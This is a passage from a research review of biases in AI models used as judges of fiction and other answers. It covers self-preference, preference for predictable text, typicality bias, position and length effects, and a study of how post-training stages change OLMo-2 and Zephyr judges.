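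| Amateur, unselected | 45.8 | 37.5% |

The judge rated the machine stories slightly above those from *The New Yorker*, although their endings were much easier to guess. Sui and colleagues find it implausible that a model's first draft could be better than edited work by professionals, and conclude that the judge misses tension. They may be right, but the judge doesn't simply reward predictable endings, since *The New Yorker* stories were the hardest to predict and still scored far above both sets of amateur stories. The judge also scores adherence to instructions, which hardly applies to a story not written to a prompt.

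Sui and colleagues then made the machine stories less predictable by giving three models a detailed plan for each story. Each plan was based on the structure of a literary story and specified what to reveal and what to hold back. With the plans, the share of wrong guesses near the end rose from 13.7 to 34.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 18.5 to 29.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 32.9 to 44.3 percent for GPT-5.2.

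The judge's scores hardly changed. Sonnet's rose by 3 points, while Opus's fell by about 1 and GPT-5.2's by 2.6, and none of these changes was statistically significant. If the judge strongly preferred predictable endings, all three scores should have fallen. It could still have a weak preference, since each model wrote only 32 stories and a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. The plans also changed the whole story, so better scenes might have made up for points lost to a less predictable ending.

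A predictable ending isn't necessarily a hopeful one, since a reader may see a character's ruin coming from the first page, and a rescue can be a complete surprise. Research on judges outside fiction comes somewhat closer to testing whether they prefer hopeful endings. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, lists "sentiment bias", a tendency to favor cheerful or neutral responses over negative or fearful ones. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes a test for this bias that varies the emotional tone of a response. But a fearful tone that would be odd in an assistant's answer may be exactly what a story's author wanted.

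No known experiment changes only a story's ending, or only the neatness of its plot, and then measures a model judge's score. The claim that model judges reward hopeful endings is therefore an inference. Machine stories tend to have tidier plots than human ones, and at least GPT-4's had happier endings. Judges often score machine stories higher, but these stories are also more polished and detailed, and either quality could explain the scores.

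Sam's story would be easy to use for a direct test. Without its last three sentences, it ends with Sam unsure that he will ever forgive himself. If the judge's score fell after that cut, the loss of hope might be the reason, but so might the shorter text or the abrupt stop. A second version could replace those sentences with three of the same length in which Sam pours another drink, and a third could leave his future open. Readers would need to rate all the versions too, because many readers may also want Sam to recover. The judge would be overrating hope only if it lowered its score for the bleak ending more than readers did.

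## Self-preference and predictable text as explanations

The experiments on vocabulary, stock phrases and endings tested which traits model judges reward. Other researchers have proposed four main explanations for why a judge would favor machine-like text.

A judge may recognize its own writing and favor it. If so, GPT judges should favor GPT's stories and Claude judges should favor Claude's, but neither should especially favor the other's. Another explanation is familiarity bias, in which a judge favors text with low perplexity, meaning text it can easily predict. Models can usually predict their own writing easily, so the judge would appear to favor itself, but it should favor equally predictable text from any other source just as much. A third explanation is typicality bias, in which human raters prefer familiar text and models trained on their choices learn the same preference. If so,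 people should favor the same text that the judges do. Judges may also favor machine text because it is better, in which case the preference should disappear when researchers compare texts of equal quality.

More than one of these explanations could be true. But recognition can't explain why Tutone's Llama judge favored other companies' models, and Żatuchin found that judges showed little preference for their own writing. Self-preference still matters here because research on it has produced most of the tests that can distinguish between the explanations.

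### The perplexity explanation

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued that self-preference is really a preference for predictable text. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which a person asked a question, read answers from two models and picked the better one or called a tie. Eight of the models in those conversations, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two sizes of Vicuna, an early open chat model, then judged the pairs of answers. The judges were given each pair in both orders, without the names of the models that had written the answers.

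To measure self-preference, the researchers looked at pairs that included the judge's own answer and compared its verdicts with people's:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when people preferred that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer, when people preferred the other)

Suppose people preferred the judge's answer in 100 pairs, and the judge agreed in 80 of them. In another 100 pairs, people preferred the other model's answer, and the judge agreed in 50. The bias is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. A judge that agreed with people 60 times in each group would have a bias of 0, because its many mistakes wouldn't favor its own answers overall.

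GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer, but only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other one, a bias of 0.52. In one pair, the user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5-Turbo went straight to the list. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also favored themselves, while three of the other models undervalued their own answers.

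The formula treats every human vote as correct, which can make a fair judge look biased. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 percent of these pairs. If its answer was actually better in every pair, and the other 12 percent of votes were careless, a judge that always chose the better answer would get the maximum bias score of 1. The real votes can't have been that bad, but the measure will tend to give strong writers high bias scores and weak writers low or negative ones.

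Next, the researchers calculated each answer's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to the judge. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose each answer. They couldn't get perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, which left six judges. Four of these favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did.

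The most relevant test for machine-text preference split the pairs by whether the judge had written one of the answers. At a given gap in perplexity, four of the six judges were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. The exceptions were Dolly and StableLM, two early open models. The researchers also tried Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which had written none of the answers but still favored predictable ones more than people did.

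These results fit familiarity bias better than recognition, but the perplexity tests didn't include GPT-4, the judge with by far the largest self-preference. Another judge, oasst-pythia-12b, favored predictable answers more than people did yet undervalued its own answers, which is odd if models find their own writing easiest to predict.

The comparison with people is also less fair than it looks, because a judge that always picks the majority's choice shows a stronger preference than individual voters do.

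Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges may favor predictable text because models are trained to lower perplexity, and because text that a judge predicts poorly may concern subjects it also handles poorly. They propose using several judges and giving less weight to any judge for which a particular text is unusually predictable.

### The same tendency in news summaries

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had already found this tendency in news summaries. They used a collection in which experts had scored 16 programs' summaries of 100 articles for coherence, fluency and two other qualities. GPT-4, which had written none of the summaries, also scored them. The researchers then used a GPT-3 model to calculate the average perplexity of the summaries that received each score.

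| Mark for coherence | Average perplexity, GPT-4's marks | Average perplexity, experts' marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none given | 7.03 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

The experts also gave higher marks to more predictable summaries, so some of the relationship probably reflects quality. But perplexity varied about four times as much across GPT-4's marks as across the experts'.

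GPT-4's coherence marks also varied with the perplexity of the articles. Summaries it gave a 2 came from articles with an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those it gave a 5. The experts' marks showed no such pattern. If the programs had written worse summaries of difficult articles, the experts should have given those summaries lower marks too. This is some of the better evidence that unfamiliar material itself lowers a judge's marks, although the averages don't show how many summaries received each mark.

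### Raters who prefer typical text

The experts showed a weaker tendency in the same direction, so judges may have learned their taste from people. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the human version typicality bias. They connect it to well-known psychological findings that people come to like things they have encountered before and that text seems truer and better to them when it is easy to process.

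To test whether raters have this bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection in which people rated each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a raw model gave it. In their formula, the reward that an answer earns from raters is

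reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the raw model) + noise

If α is above zero, raters give the more typical of two equally good answers a higher score. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. At the lower estimate, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival wins about 59 percent of the time.

However, even when two answers are equally correct, the clearer one can be both more helpful and easier to predict. The judges' apparent preference for typical text may therefore be partly a preference for clear writing.

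*Verbalized Sampling* also works out what this bias would do to a model that learns from the ratings. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(probability under the raw model)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original habits. Suppose two story openings are equally good, but the raw model is three times as likely to write one as the other. If γ is 2, the trained model is nine times as likely to write it. Many possible openings are about equally good, so even a slight bias among raters could greatly narrow what the model writes. The measured α can't be used directly in this formula, because the researchers estimated it from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

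This describes a writing model, but a reward model could acquire the bias more directly. It is trained to predict the ratings, so if raters give extra credit for typical text, accurate predictions will include that credit.

Typicality bias could therefore explain why general readers and model judges both tend to prefer machine stories. It explains less well why the judges' preference was so much stronger in the experiment with five-sentence stories. It also can't easily explain a preference for "Elara" and similar names, to which raw models probably assign a low likelihood. Familiarity bias could explain that preference if post-training has made the names predictable to the judge.

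### When the judge's own answer is right

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, whose answers a program can check. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven models. The better a judge was at a task, the more often it chose its own answers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82.

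The researchers then looked only at pairs with one right answer and one wrong one, and calculated two figures:

legitimate share = times the judge chose its own right answer / times it chose its own answer

harmful rate = times the judge chose its own wrong answer / times its own answer was wrong

A judge's legitimate share and harmful rate can both be high. Suppose its own answer is right in 90 of 100 pairs and wrong in the other 10, and it chooses its own answer in 88 of the first group and 8 of the second. Its legitimate share is 88/96, or 92 percent, and its harmful rate is 8/10, or 80 percent. The judge would seem fair or badly biased depending on which figure someone looked at.

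When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers to mathematics problems against another model's, about 97 percent of its choices in its own favor were correct. When its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it chose its own 86 percent of the time.

### Substituting another model's wrong answer

A harmful rate of 86 percent seems to show strong favoritism, but a judge that got a problem wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again:

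self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer over the better one) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer over the same better one)

For example, Qwen2.5-7B judged pairs of answers to open-ended instructions. It gave the worse answer an average probability of 37.6 percent when it had written that answer itself, and about 33 percent when another model had written it. Its self-preference is therefore 4.9 points, but a study without the comparison to another model's answers would have reported 37.6.

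The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, using 16 models and 9 datasets. On average, it accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original methods measured. It reduced measured self-preference by an average of 98.8 percent for mathematics, but only 79.2 percent for open-ended instructions and 67.6 percent for questions about truthfulness. Self-preference may therefore be a bigger problem in fiction than the overall average suggests. But for the open-ended tasks, a vote among other models decided which answer was better, so those results depend on model judges too.

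Averages like these can also hide real bias. Some judges chose their own wrong answers less often than other models' wrong answers, which counts as a reduction of more than 100 percent. For mathematics, the average combines a reduction of 117 percent for a small Llama model with one of 63 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, which kept a self-preference of 20 points. That last figure comes from only 20 problems, but the larger models tended to keep more of their bias.

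The main evidence for the recognition explanation had come from one of the four studies, in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that judges better at identifying their own summaries also favored them more. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with the control, GPT-4 was about 18 points less likely to choose its own poor summaries of one set of news articles than other models' poor summaries. There were only 59 such summaries, but they showed no sign of favoritism.

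Roytburg and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to uncertainty. They found that judges were about as unsure when the wrong answer was their own as when it was another model's. But familiarity bias would also make a judge treat the two kinds of wrong answer alike. If a judge favors fluent, predictable text from any model, it will also tend to favor the substitute answer, and the subtraction will remove that preference along with the effect of guessing. The experiment is therefore good evidence against recognition as the main cause, but it leaves familiarity bias largely untested.

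### Judging criteria one at a time

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested familiarity more directly and also found stronger self-preference in some newer models. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged whether each answer met a series of yes-or-no criteria. The criteria were instructions such as "no commas" for one set of tasks, tests that a piece of code had to pass for another, and doctors' standards for medical advice for a third.

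The researchers looked at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

ratio = judge's rate of wrong passes for its own answers / its average rate for unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the code tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures, or 38 percent, compared with an average of 1.9 percent of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 20. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with other models' code, but the gap of 36 percentage points is still large. Most judges had ratios between 1 and 2 on code, and nearly all had ratios below 1.5 on simple instructions.

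GPT-5's failures may have been hard for any judge to spot. The researchers therefore grouped answers by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, and compared answers of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. Repeated misunderstanding could still explain some of this without any self-preference, because a model that misreads a programming task when it writes the code may misread it the same way when it judges the result.

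To test familiarity, the researchers divided all the answers into four groups by how predictable they were to the judge. If predictability (low perplexity) were the whole explanation, a judge should treat its own answers and other models' answers alike within each group. The researchers also asked each judge whether it had written an answer, and calculated separate ratios for its own answers that it recognized and those it didn't. Both tests used the nine open-weight judges.

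| Task | Ratio for the most predictable quarter of answers | Ratio when the judge recognized its own answer | Ratio when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical advice | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Simple instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

For code, self-preference remained at low perplexity and was much stronger when the judge recognized its own work. This counts against familiarity as a complete explanation. The evidence is much weaker for medical advice, where very little self-preference remained at low perplexity, and absent for simple instructions, where none remained.

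The perplexity test is also fairly coarse. A quarter of all answers covers a wide range of predictability, and the judge's own answers may have been the most predictable ones within it. Judges' own answers rarely fell into the less predictable groups, so the ratios for those groups were too unstable to use. Recognition is an imperfect test too, because a judge may be more likely to claim an answer as its own if it thinks the answer is correct. The judge's high opinion of the answer would then lead to the recognition, rather than result from it.

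### Measures that hold quality fixed

Two more measures compare a judge's rating of its own answer with someone else's rating of the same answer. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a "gold" score, which stands for the answer's actual quality, from the judge's score. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares a judge's ranking of its own medical answer with the ranking from a panel of outside judges. Every judge in that study ranked its own answer more favorably than the panel did, even after the researchers accounted for answer order and generous scoring.

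| Study | What decides quality | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Wataoka and colleagues | People's votes | Agreement with people when they prefer the judge's answer and when they prefer the other |
| Chen and colleagues | Answer keys and code tests | The judge's own answer and the correct one |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Answer keys, or votes by other models | The judge's wrong answer and another model's |
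| Pombal and colleagues | Program checks, or a vote of five models for medical advice | Leniency toward itself and toward unrelated models |
| *Beyond the Surface* | Gold scores | The judge's score and the gold score |
| *The Judge Is Not Impartial* | Ranks from outside judges | The judge's rank and the outside ranks |

These studies measure somewhat different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Roytburg and colleagues subtract a judge's preference for any model's wrong answer. Chen and colleagues use answer keys and don't subtract this preference, so their harmful rate includes guesswork and familiarity as well as favoritism. The ratio in the rubric study can be very large when a judge is very accurate about other models' work, as GPT-5 was with code.

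For stories, the most important difference is whether people or other models provide the quality ratings. Suppose a judge gives its own story 4.5 out of 5, several other model judges give it an average of 4.4, and readers give it 3.3. The judge's self-preference is only 0.1 points when measured against the other models, but it overrates the story by 1.2 points compared with readers. Using other models as the standard leaves out of the measurement any taste that the models share, including a taste for machine-like prose.

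Models share some errors. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all 12 writing models had failed, so any "pass" was a mistake. Judges from five different model families tended to pass the same failures, on both simple instructions and code, although agreement was modest. When the five judges voted as a committee, GPT-5's ratio on code fell from 20 to about 4. A committee can cancel out one judge's preference for its own work, but it will keep a preference that most of its members share.

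### From checkable answers to stories

Almost all of this evidence comes from chat, news summaries, mathematics, code and medical advice. The closest test to fiction is in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used the list of 200 story constraints from Jung and colleagues' study of style and plot. Ten models each chose the 20 constraints they considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one. Every selection consisted of ready-made sentences from the list, so no model could recognize its own prose style.

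Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also ranked its selections among the best. The researchers then controlled for how good each model's selections were and how severe each judge was, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95 percent range from −0.05 to 0.06. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but another analysis of all ten that let the effect vary by judge found no significant self-preference.

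A simple program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance. The selections therefore differed in ways that judges might recognize, but judges didn't favor their own. If self-preference in fiction exists, it probably depends more on the wording of the prose than on the choice of story ingredients. Both style recognition and familiarity bias could explain that, so this experiment can't separate them. The experiment also used lists of constraints rather than finished stories, so its results may not apply to finished stories.

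Judges are probably uncertain about fiction too, since two stories may be even harder to compare than two solutions to a problem. But uncertainty alone can't produce a consistent preference for machine stories, because a judge that can't tell which of two stories is better should choose the machine's about half the time. Tutone's judge chose the machine's far more often than that. Uncertainty could still contribute if it makes judges rely on easy cues that machine stories tend to have, such as length, detail or polish.

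Familiarity bias, in which a judge prefers a predictable story to a better but less predictable one, remains plausible for fiction, though the direct evidence is thin. In Tutone's study, both the readers and the judge gave lower scores to less predictable human stories, and those lower scores may have been deserved. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites findings that quality falls when text is either too predictable or too improbable. The paper also tests whether judges' preference for predictable text changes from one stage of training to the next.

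A stronger test would use two judges that find different stories predictable. Suppose one judge can predict a lighthouse story more easily than a courtroom story, and the other can predict the courtroom story more easily. If familiarity bias drives their choices, each should prefer the story it predicts more easily. If both prefer the lighthouse story, a shared preference or the story's quality is a more likely explanation. Researchers could choose two stories that readers like equally, which would make quality a less likely explanation.

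Fiction has no correct answers, so judges' preferences have to be compared with those of readers, and the result depends on which readers are chosen. The judges of the five-sentence stories mainly exaggerated a real difference if general readers are the standard, but they preferred the wrong stories if experts are.

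## Does training teach a judge to prefer predictable stories?

If model judges do favor predictable stories, they may learn to do so during post-training. This training makes a model's own stories more alike, and it could also lead the model to prefer such stories when it judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this idea in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*. The "twin" is a judge whose preferences have narrowed along with its writing. If judges were like this, a model that learned to write more originally would score no higher, and might even score lower.

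Wataoka and colleagues tested finished models, as did Tutone, so their results can't show when a preference began. Nik Khah and Bahreini used two families of open 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has four copies: the raw model, one trained on example answers, one trained further on preference data, and a final one that also went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zephyr, from Hugging Face, has three, because its training started from the raw model Mistral 7B and ended with the preference data. All seven copies both wrote and judged stories.

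### A score for surprise

Each copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as a request for a story about the last phone call ever made. The researchers dropped 11 empty answers, which left 1,389 stories.

They gave each story a surprise score, the natural logarithm of its perplexity for a given reading model. The score is an average per token, measured in nats. A story with a score of 2 has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4.

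The first version of the score made short texts look original. The opening tokens of any text are hard to predict because the reading model has no earlier text to indicate the subject. If this adds 12 nats in total, it raises the average by 0.06 nats per token in a 200-token text, but by 4 in a three-token text. One OLMo-2 answer was just the word "Silence" and scored 6.2 nats per token. To correct this, the researchers put the writing prompt before each story to indicate its subject, and averaged over the story's tokens alone.

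### How the writers changed

| Stories written by | Surprise to the other family's raw model | Surprise to its own family's final model, minus surprise to its own raw model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw | 1.915 | +0.434 |
| OLMo-2, after example answers | 9.2% lower | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2, after preference data | 7.0% lower | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2, final | 7.7% lower | −0.581 |
| Zephyr, raw | 2.105 | +0.243 |
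| Zephyr, after example answers | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
| Zephyr, after preference data (final) | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |

Post-training made both families' stories more predictable to an outside model, and the effect was much larger for Zephyr. The score is a logarithm, so Zephyr's drop from 2.105 to 1.581 nats means that perplexity fell from 8.2 to 4.9. Nearly all of the change occurred during training on the example answers.

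The last column shows that training also made a family's writing more familiar to that family. The raw model's stories were the least familiar for all ten prompts. Some of this is automatic, because each family's raw and final models scored their own stories, and a model predicts its own text easily. OLMo-2's two middle copies avoid that problem, and their stories still became more familiar from one stage to the next.

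In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found a related narrowing in OLMo 3, the next generation. The raw model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, measured by similarity in meaning. After post-training the figure was about 2.6, although the wording became more varied. Yet a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the trained models' stories to the raw model's in more than 97 percent of pairs, so the narrower writing may also be better.

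### Reading a verdict from two probabilities

Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each judge two stories labeled A and B, followed by the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response", and recorded the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. They did this instead of asking for a written verdict because raw models often can't follow instructions. If the probabilities are 0.30 for "A" and 0.20 for "B", the judge's probability of picking A is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20), or 60 percent. They then swapped the stories and averaged the two results, so a story that gets 60 percent in first place and 50 percent in second has a pick probability of 55 percent.

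They also asked which story was better. Their code only replaced one word, so the judges read "The more better response is Response".

A judge that can't tell good writing from bad still produces probabilities, so the researchers first ran a competence check. Each judge compared 60 stories with copies whose words were in random order. To pass, it had to prefer the intact story at least 80 percent of the time and do better than chance by a standard statistical test. Every judge passed when asked which story was better, so those results are the most trustworthy.

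For the main test, each judge compared 200 pairs of intact stories by the other family. The two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training. The researchers then fitted this equation:

pick probability of X = a + b × (surprise of X − surprise of Y) + c × (log length of X − log length of Y)

The slope b measures how much the judge's choice depends on predictability when the two stories are equally long. A negative slope means the judge favors the more predictable story.

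For the raw OLMo-2 judge, b was −0.057. If X has a surprise score of 1.6 and Y has a score of 2.0, the gap of 0.4 is about the average between the stories it read. The probability of picking X then changes by −0.057 × (1.6 − 2.0) = 0.023, so a judge that would otherwise be undecided picks X, the more predictable story, 52.3 percent of the time.

### How little the judges moved

If training produced twins, the slopes should become more negative at each stage. The last column of the table below converts each slope into percentage points for a pair with the average gap.

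| Judge, asked which story is better | Slope b | Shift toward the more predictable story |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw | −0.057 | 2.3 |
| OLMo-2, after example answers | −0.048 | 1.9 |
| OLMo-2, after preference data | −0.064 | 2.6 |
| OLMo-2, final | −0.069 | 2.8 |
| Zephyr, raw | +0.024 | −0.8 |
| Zephyr, after example answers | +0.023 | −0.8 |
| Zephyr, after preference data (final) | +0.076 | −2.5 |

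OLMo-2's preference for predictable stories grew by about half a point from the raw model to the final one. Zephyr's judges slightly preferred less predictable stories, and the final judge had the strongest such preference. When the researchers instead measured surprise with the judge's own raw model, Zephyr's final judge moved toward predictable stories, but only by about half a point.

With only ten prompts, the true change could be larger than the measured one. To estimate how much larger, the researchers redrew the ten prompts at random 5,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the change in slope each time. OLMo-2's final judge had the highest upper limit at 95 percent confidence, 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The researchers chose this calculation after seeing the main results, and resampling only ten prompts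 can put the limit too low.

The limit rules out a large effect of training in these models, but not a doubling of OLMo-2's original preference, which was only about 2.5 points.

It is harder to establish whether the judges prefer more or less predictable stories, because later copies wrote more predictable ones. A judge that favored predictable stories would make many of the same choices as one that favored stories from later stages. When the researchers used only the longer stories and held the difference in stage fixed, OLMo-2's final slope changed from negative to slightly positive. They therefore claim only that they found no growing preference for predictable stories, and not that the judges lean either way.

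### What training did change

The judges became more sensitive to length, though not always in the same direction. This table uses the other slope, c, to estimate the advantage, in percentage points, of a story twice as long as its rival, assuming the logarithms are natural.

| Question | OLMo-2, raw | OLMo-2, final | Zephyr, raw | Zephyr, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more creative? | 0.3 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 14.0 |
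| Which is better? | −4.8 | −11.0 | 4.9 | 12.1 |

These effects are several times larger than those of predictability. But a limit of 220 tokens cut off some of the longest stories mid-sentence, which may be why OLMo-2's judges preferred shorter stories. The researchers didn't record which stories were cut off, so they couldn't separate the effect of length from that of missing endings.

When the question was about creativity, display order also mattered more after training. Swapping the two stories changed the raw OLMo-2 judge's probabilities by 15 points on average and the final judge's by 37. For Zephyr, the change rose from 15 points to 21, with a dip after the example answers.

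The judges' responses to the word "creative" changed the most. The next table shows how often each judge preferred an intact story to its scrambled copy.

| Judge | Asked for the more creative story | Asked for the better story |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after example answers | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after preference data | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, raw | 88% | 97% |
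| Zephyr, after example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after preference data (final) | 40% | 98% |

Most of the trained judges that failed answered "A" whichever story came first, so they scored near 50 percent. The copy of Zephyr trained on example answers instead chose the scrambled text 87 percent of the time. It put 99 percent of its probability on the two answer letters, so it was answering the question. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning unusual. A common definition of creativity requires both novelty and value, and scrambled text has only novelty.

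The question's wording caused the failure. The two judges tested still failed when the researchers put the same question in the chat format each model had seen in training. Both passed in either format when the question used the word "better", and they also passed after the researchers corrected the grammar.

The same Zephyr judge could still choose sensibly between real stories. It preferred a story about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its own prompt and broke off at "I wish". But it also preferred a story that ended with a stray "Word count: 153" to one without that mistake. On real pairs, no trained judge favored the predictable story more than its raw model did when asked about creativity, and Zephyr's final judge leaned toward the less predictable one.

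These results show that a small judge can give very different answers to two questions people might treat as interchangeable. Tutone's Llama judge was ten times as large, and its prompt defined "creativity", so we can't conclude that it misunderstood the word.

### A failed attempt to separate predictability from quality

A cleaner test would use pairs of stories by the same writer, equal in length and quality but different in predictability. The researchers tried to make such pairs with Zephyr's final model, this time letting it finish its stories.

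When asked for an improbable story, the model wrote about apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms, and the results were, if anything, slightly more predictable than its ordinary stories. Raising the sampling temperature made the stories less predictable, by an average of 0.77 nats per token, but damaged the writing. In one of these stories, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character then asks why the river is missing from the map.

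The third method paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Some of the widest gaps will be flukes, so the researchers chose pairs using half of each story's tokens and measured the gap again on the other half. The gap was 0.26 nats on the tokens used to choose the pairs and 0.18 nats on the rest.

The two researchers then scored four pairs from each of the last two methods for coherence, without knowing which story was which. They had decided beforehand that every story meant to be less predictable must score at least 3 out of 5, with a median of at least 4, and both methods failed. Across all eight pairs, three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower, compared with one of the more predictable ones, and the researchers preferred the more predictable story in six pairs.

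They never showed these pairs to a model judge. If a judge had chosen the predictable story, it might have been penalizing contradictions, as the two readers probably were. The failure also shows the risk of treating a high surprise score as a sign of originality, at least for a writer this weak.

### Where else the preference could come from

The study is evidence against one account of familiarity bias, that post-training by itself makes a judge increasingly prefer predictable stories. It is weaker evidence against Zhang and colleagues' account, in which the preference comes from human raters, because neither model family learned directly from human preferences. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 technical report, describes using GPT-4o to rate answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used ratings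 by GPT-4 and no human annotation. GPT-4o and GPT-4 may have passed on some human taste, but a model trained on readers' own choices between stories could change more.

The preference could also begin before post-training. The raw OLMo-2 judge already leaned toward predictable stories, but the raw Zephyr judge didn't. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in the values reward models favor to the raw models they were built from, so judges could plausibly inherit preferences about prose in a similar way.

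Research on self-preference gives this idea some support. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues found that the raw Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answers 25.6 percentage points more often than a panel of stronger models chose them, while the difference for the post-trained version was 0.2 points. But a raw model that was only guessing would choose its own answers half the time. If the panel chose those answers a quarter of the time, guessing alone would look like a bias of 25 points. The competence check helps to guard against this error.

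Even a judge that passes the scrambled-text test may be a poor judge of fiction. When Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with ones written for a different prompt, their judges picked the story that fitted the prompt only 50 to 70 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 mini's overwhelming preference for OLMo 3's trained stories suggests that a capable judge would often have chosen the later, more predictable story on quality alone. The 7-billion-parameter judges' choices hardly depended on predictability, perhaps partly because these judges missed the differences in quality that accompanied it.

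Larger judges may also behave differently. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that order effects are generally worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that size and written reasoning reduce them. But they don't always disappear. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four open judges with 27 to 72 billion parameters on general questions, and swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4 percent of the verdicts.

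Awuni and colleagues also tested judges on text by their own model families, which the twin study left out. They compared the support each family's answers got from different judges, so that the quality of the answers wouldn't be mistaken for bias. Each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Same-family answers were also about twice as predictable per token to the judge, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference. But their own families' writing had become more familiar to both OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and their judges never read any of it.

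### Stories by people

The twin study also used no human-written stories, which may be much less predictable than the stories its judges read. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) had 28 models continue stories from *The New Yorker* and from writing workshops. The models typically found the human author's next sentence two to four times as surprising as their own. By comparison, the raw Zephyr's stories were only about 1.3 times as surprising as the trained model's. Part of Sui's gap arises because models easily predict their own text, but even a weak preference for predictability could matter across so wide a gap. If a human story were 1.5 nats more surprising than a machine story, OLMo-2's final slope would give the machine story an advantage of about 10 points, assuming the same straight line still applied.

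A preference for predictable stories would also be harder to defend with good human writing. Sui found that less predictable stories tended to have higher quality scores, with smaller gains at the extremes. Zephyr's less predictable stories were often incoherent, so a judge could be right to prefer its predictable ones.

Training could increase a judge's preference for machine stories without changing its preference for predictable ones. In the experiment with five-sentence stories, the machine stories were longer than the human ones, and post-training made Zephyr's judges favor longer stories more strongly.

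## What changes when the judge is told who wrote the text

In most of the experiments so far, nobody told the judges who had written the texts. When researchers do, model judges usually favor a text labeled as human-written over the same text labeled as machine-written. This is attribution bias, a change in the verdict caused by information about the author. A judge can have this bias and also favor machine-written stories, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

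### One bus story in thirty styles

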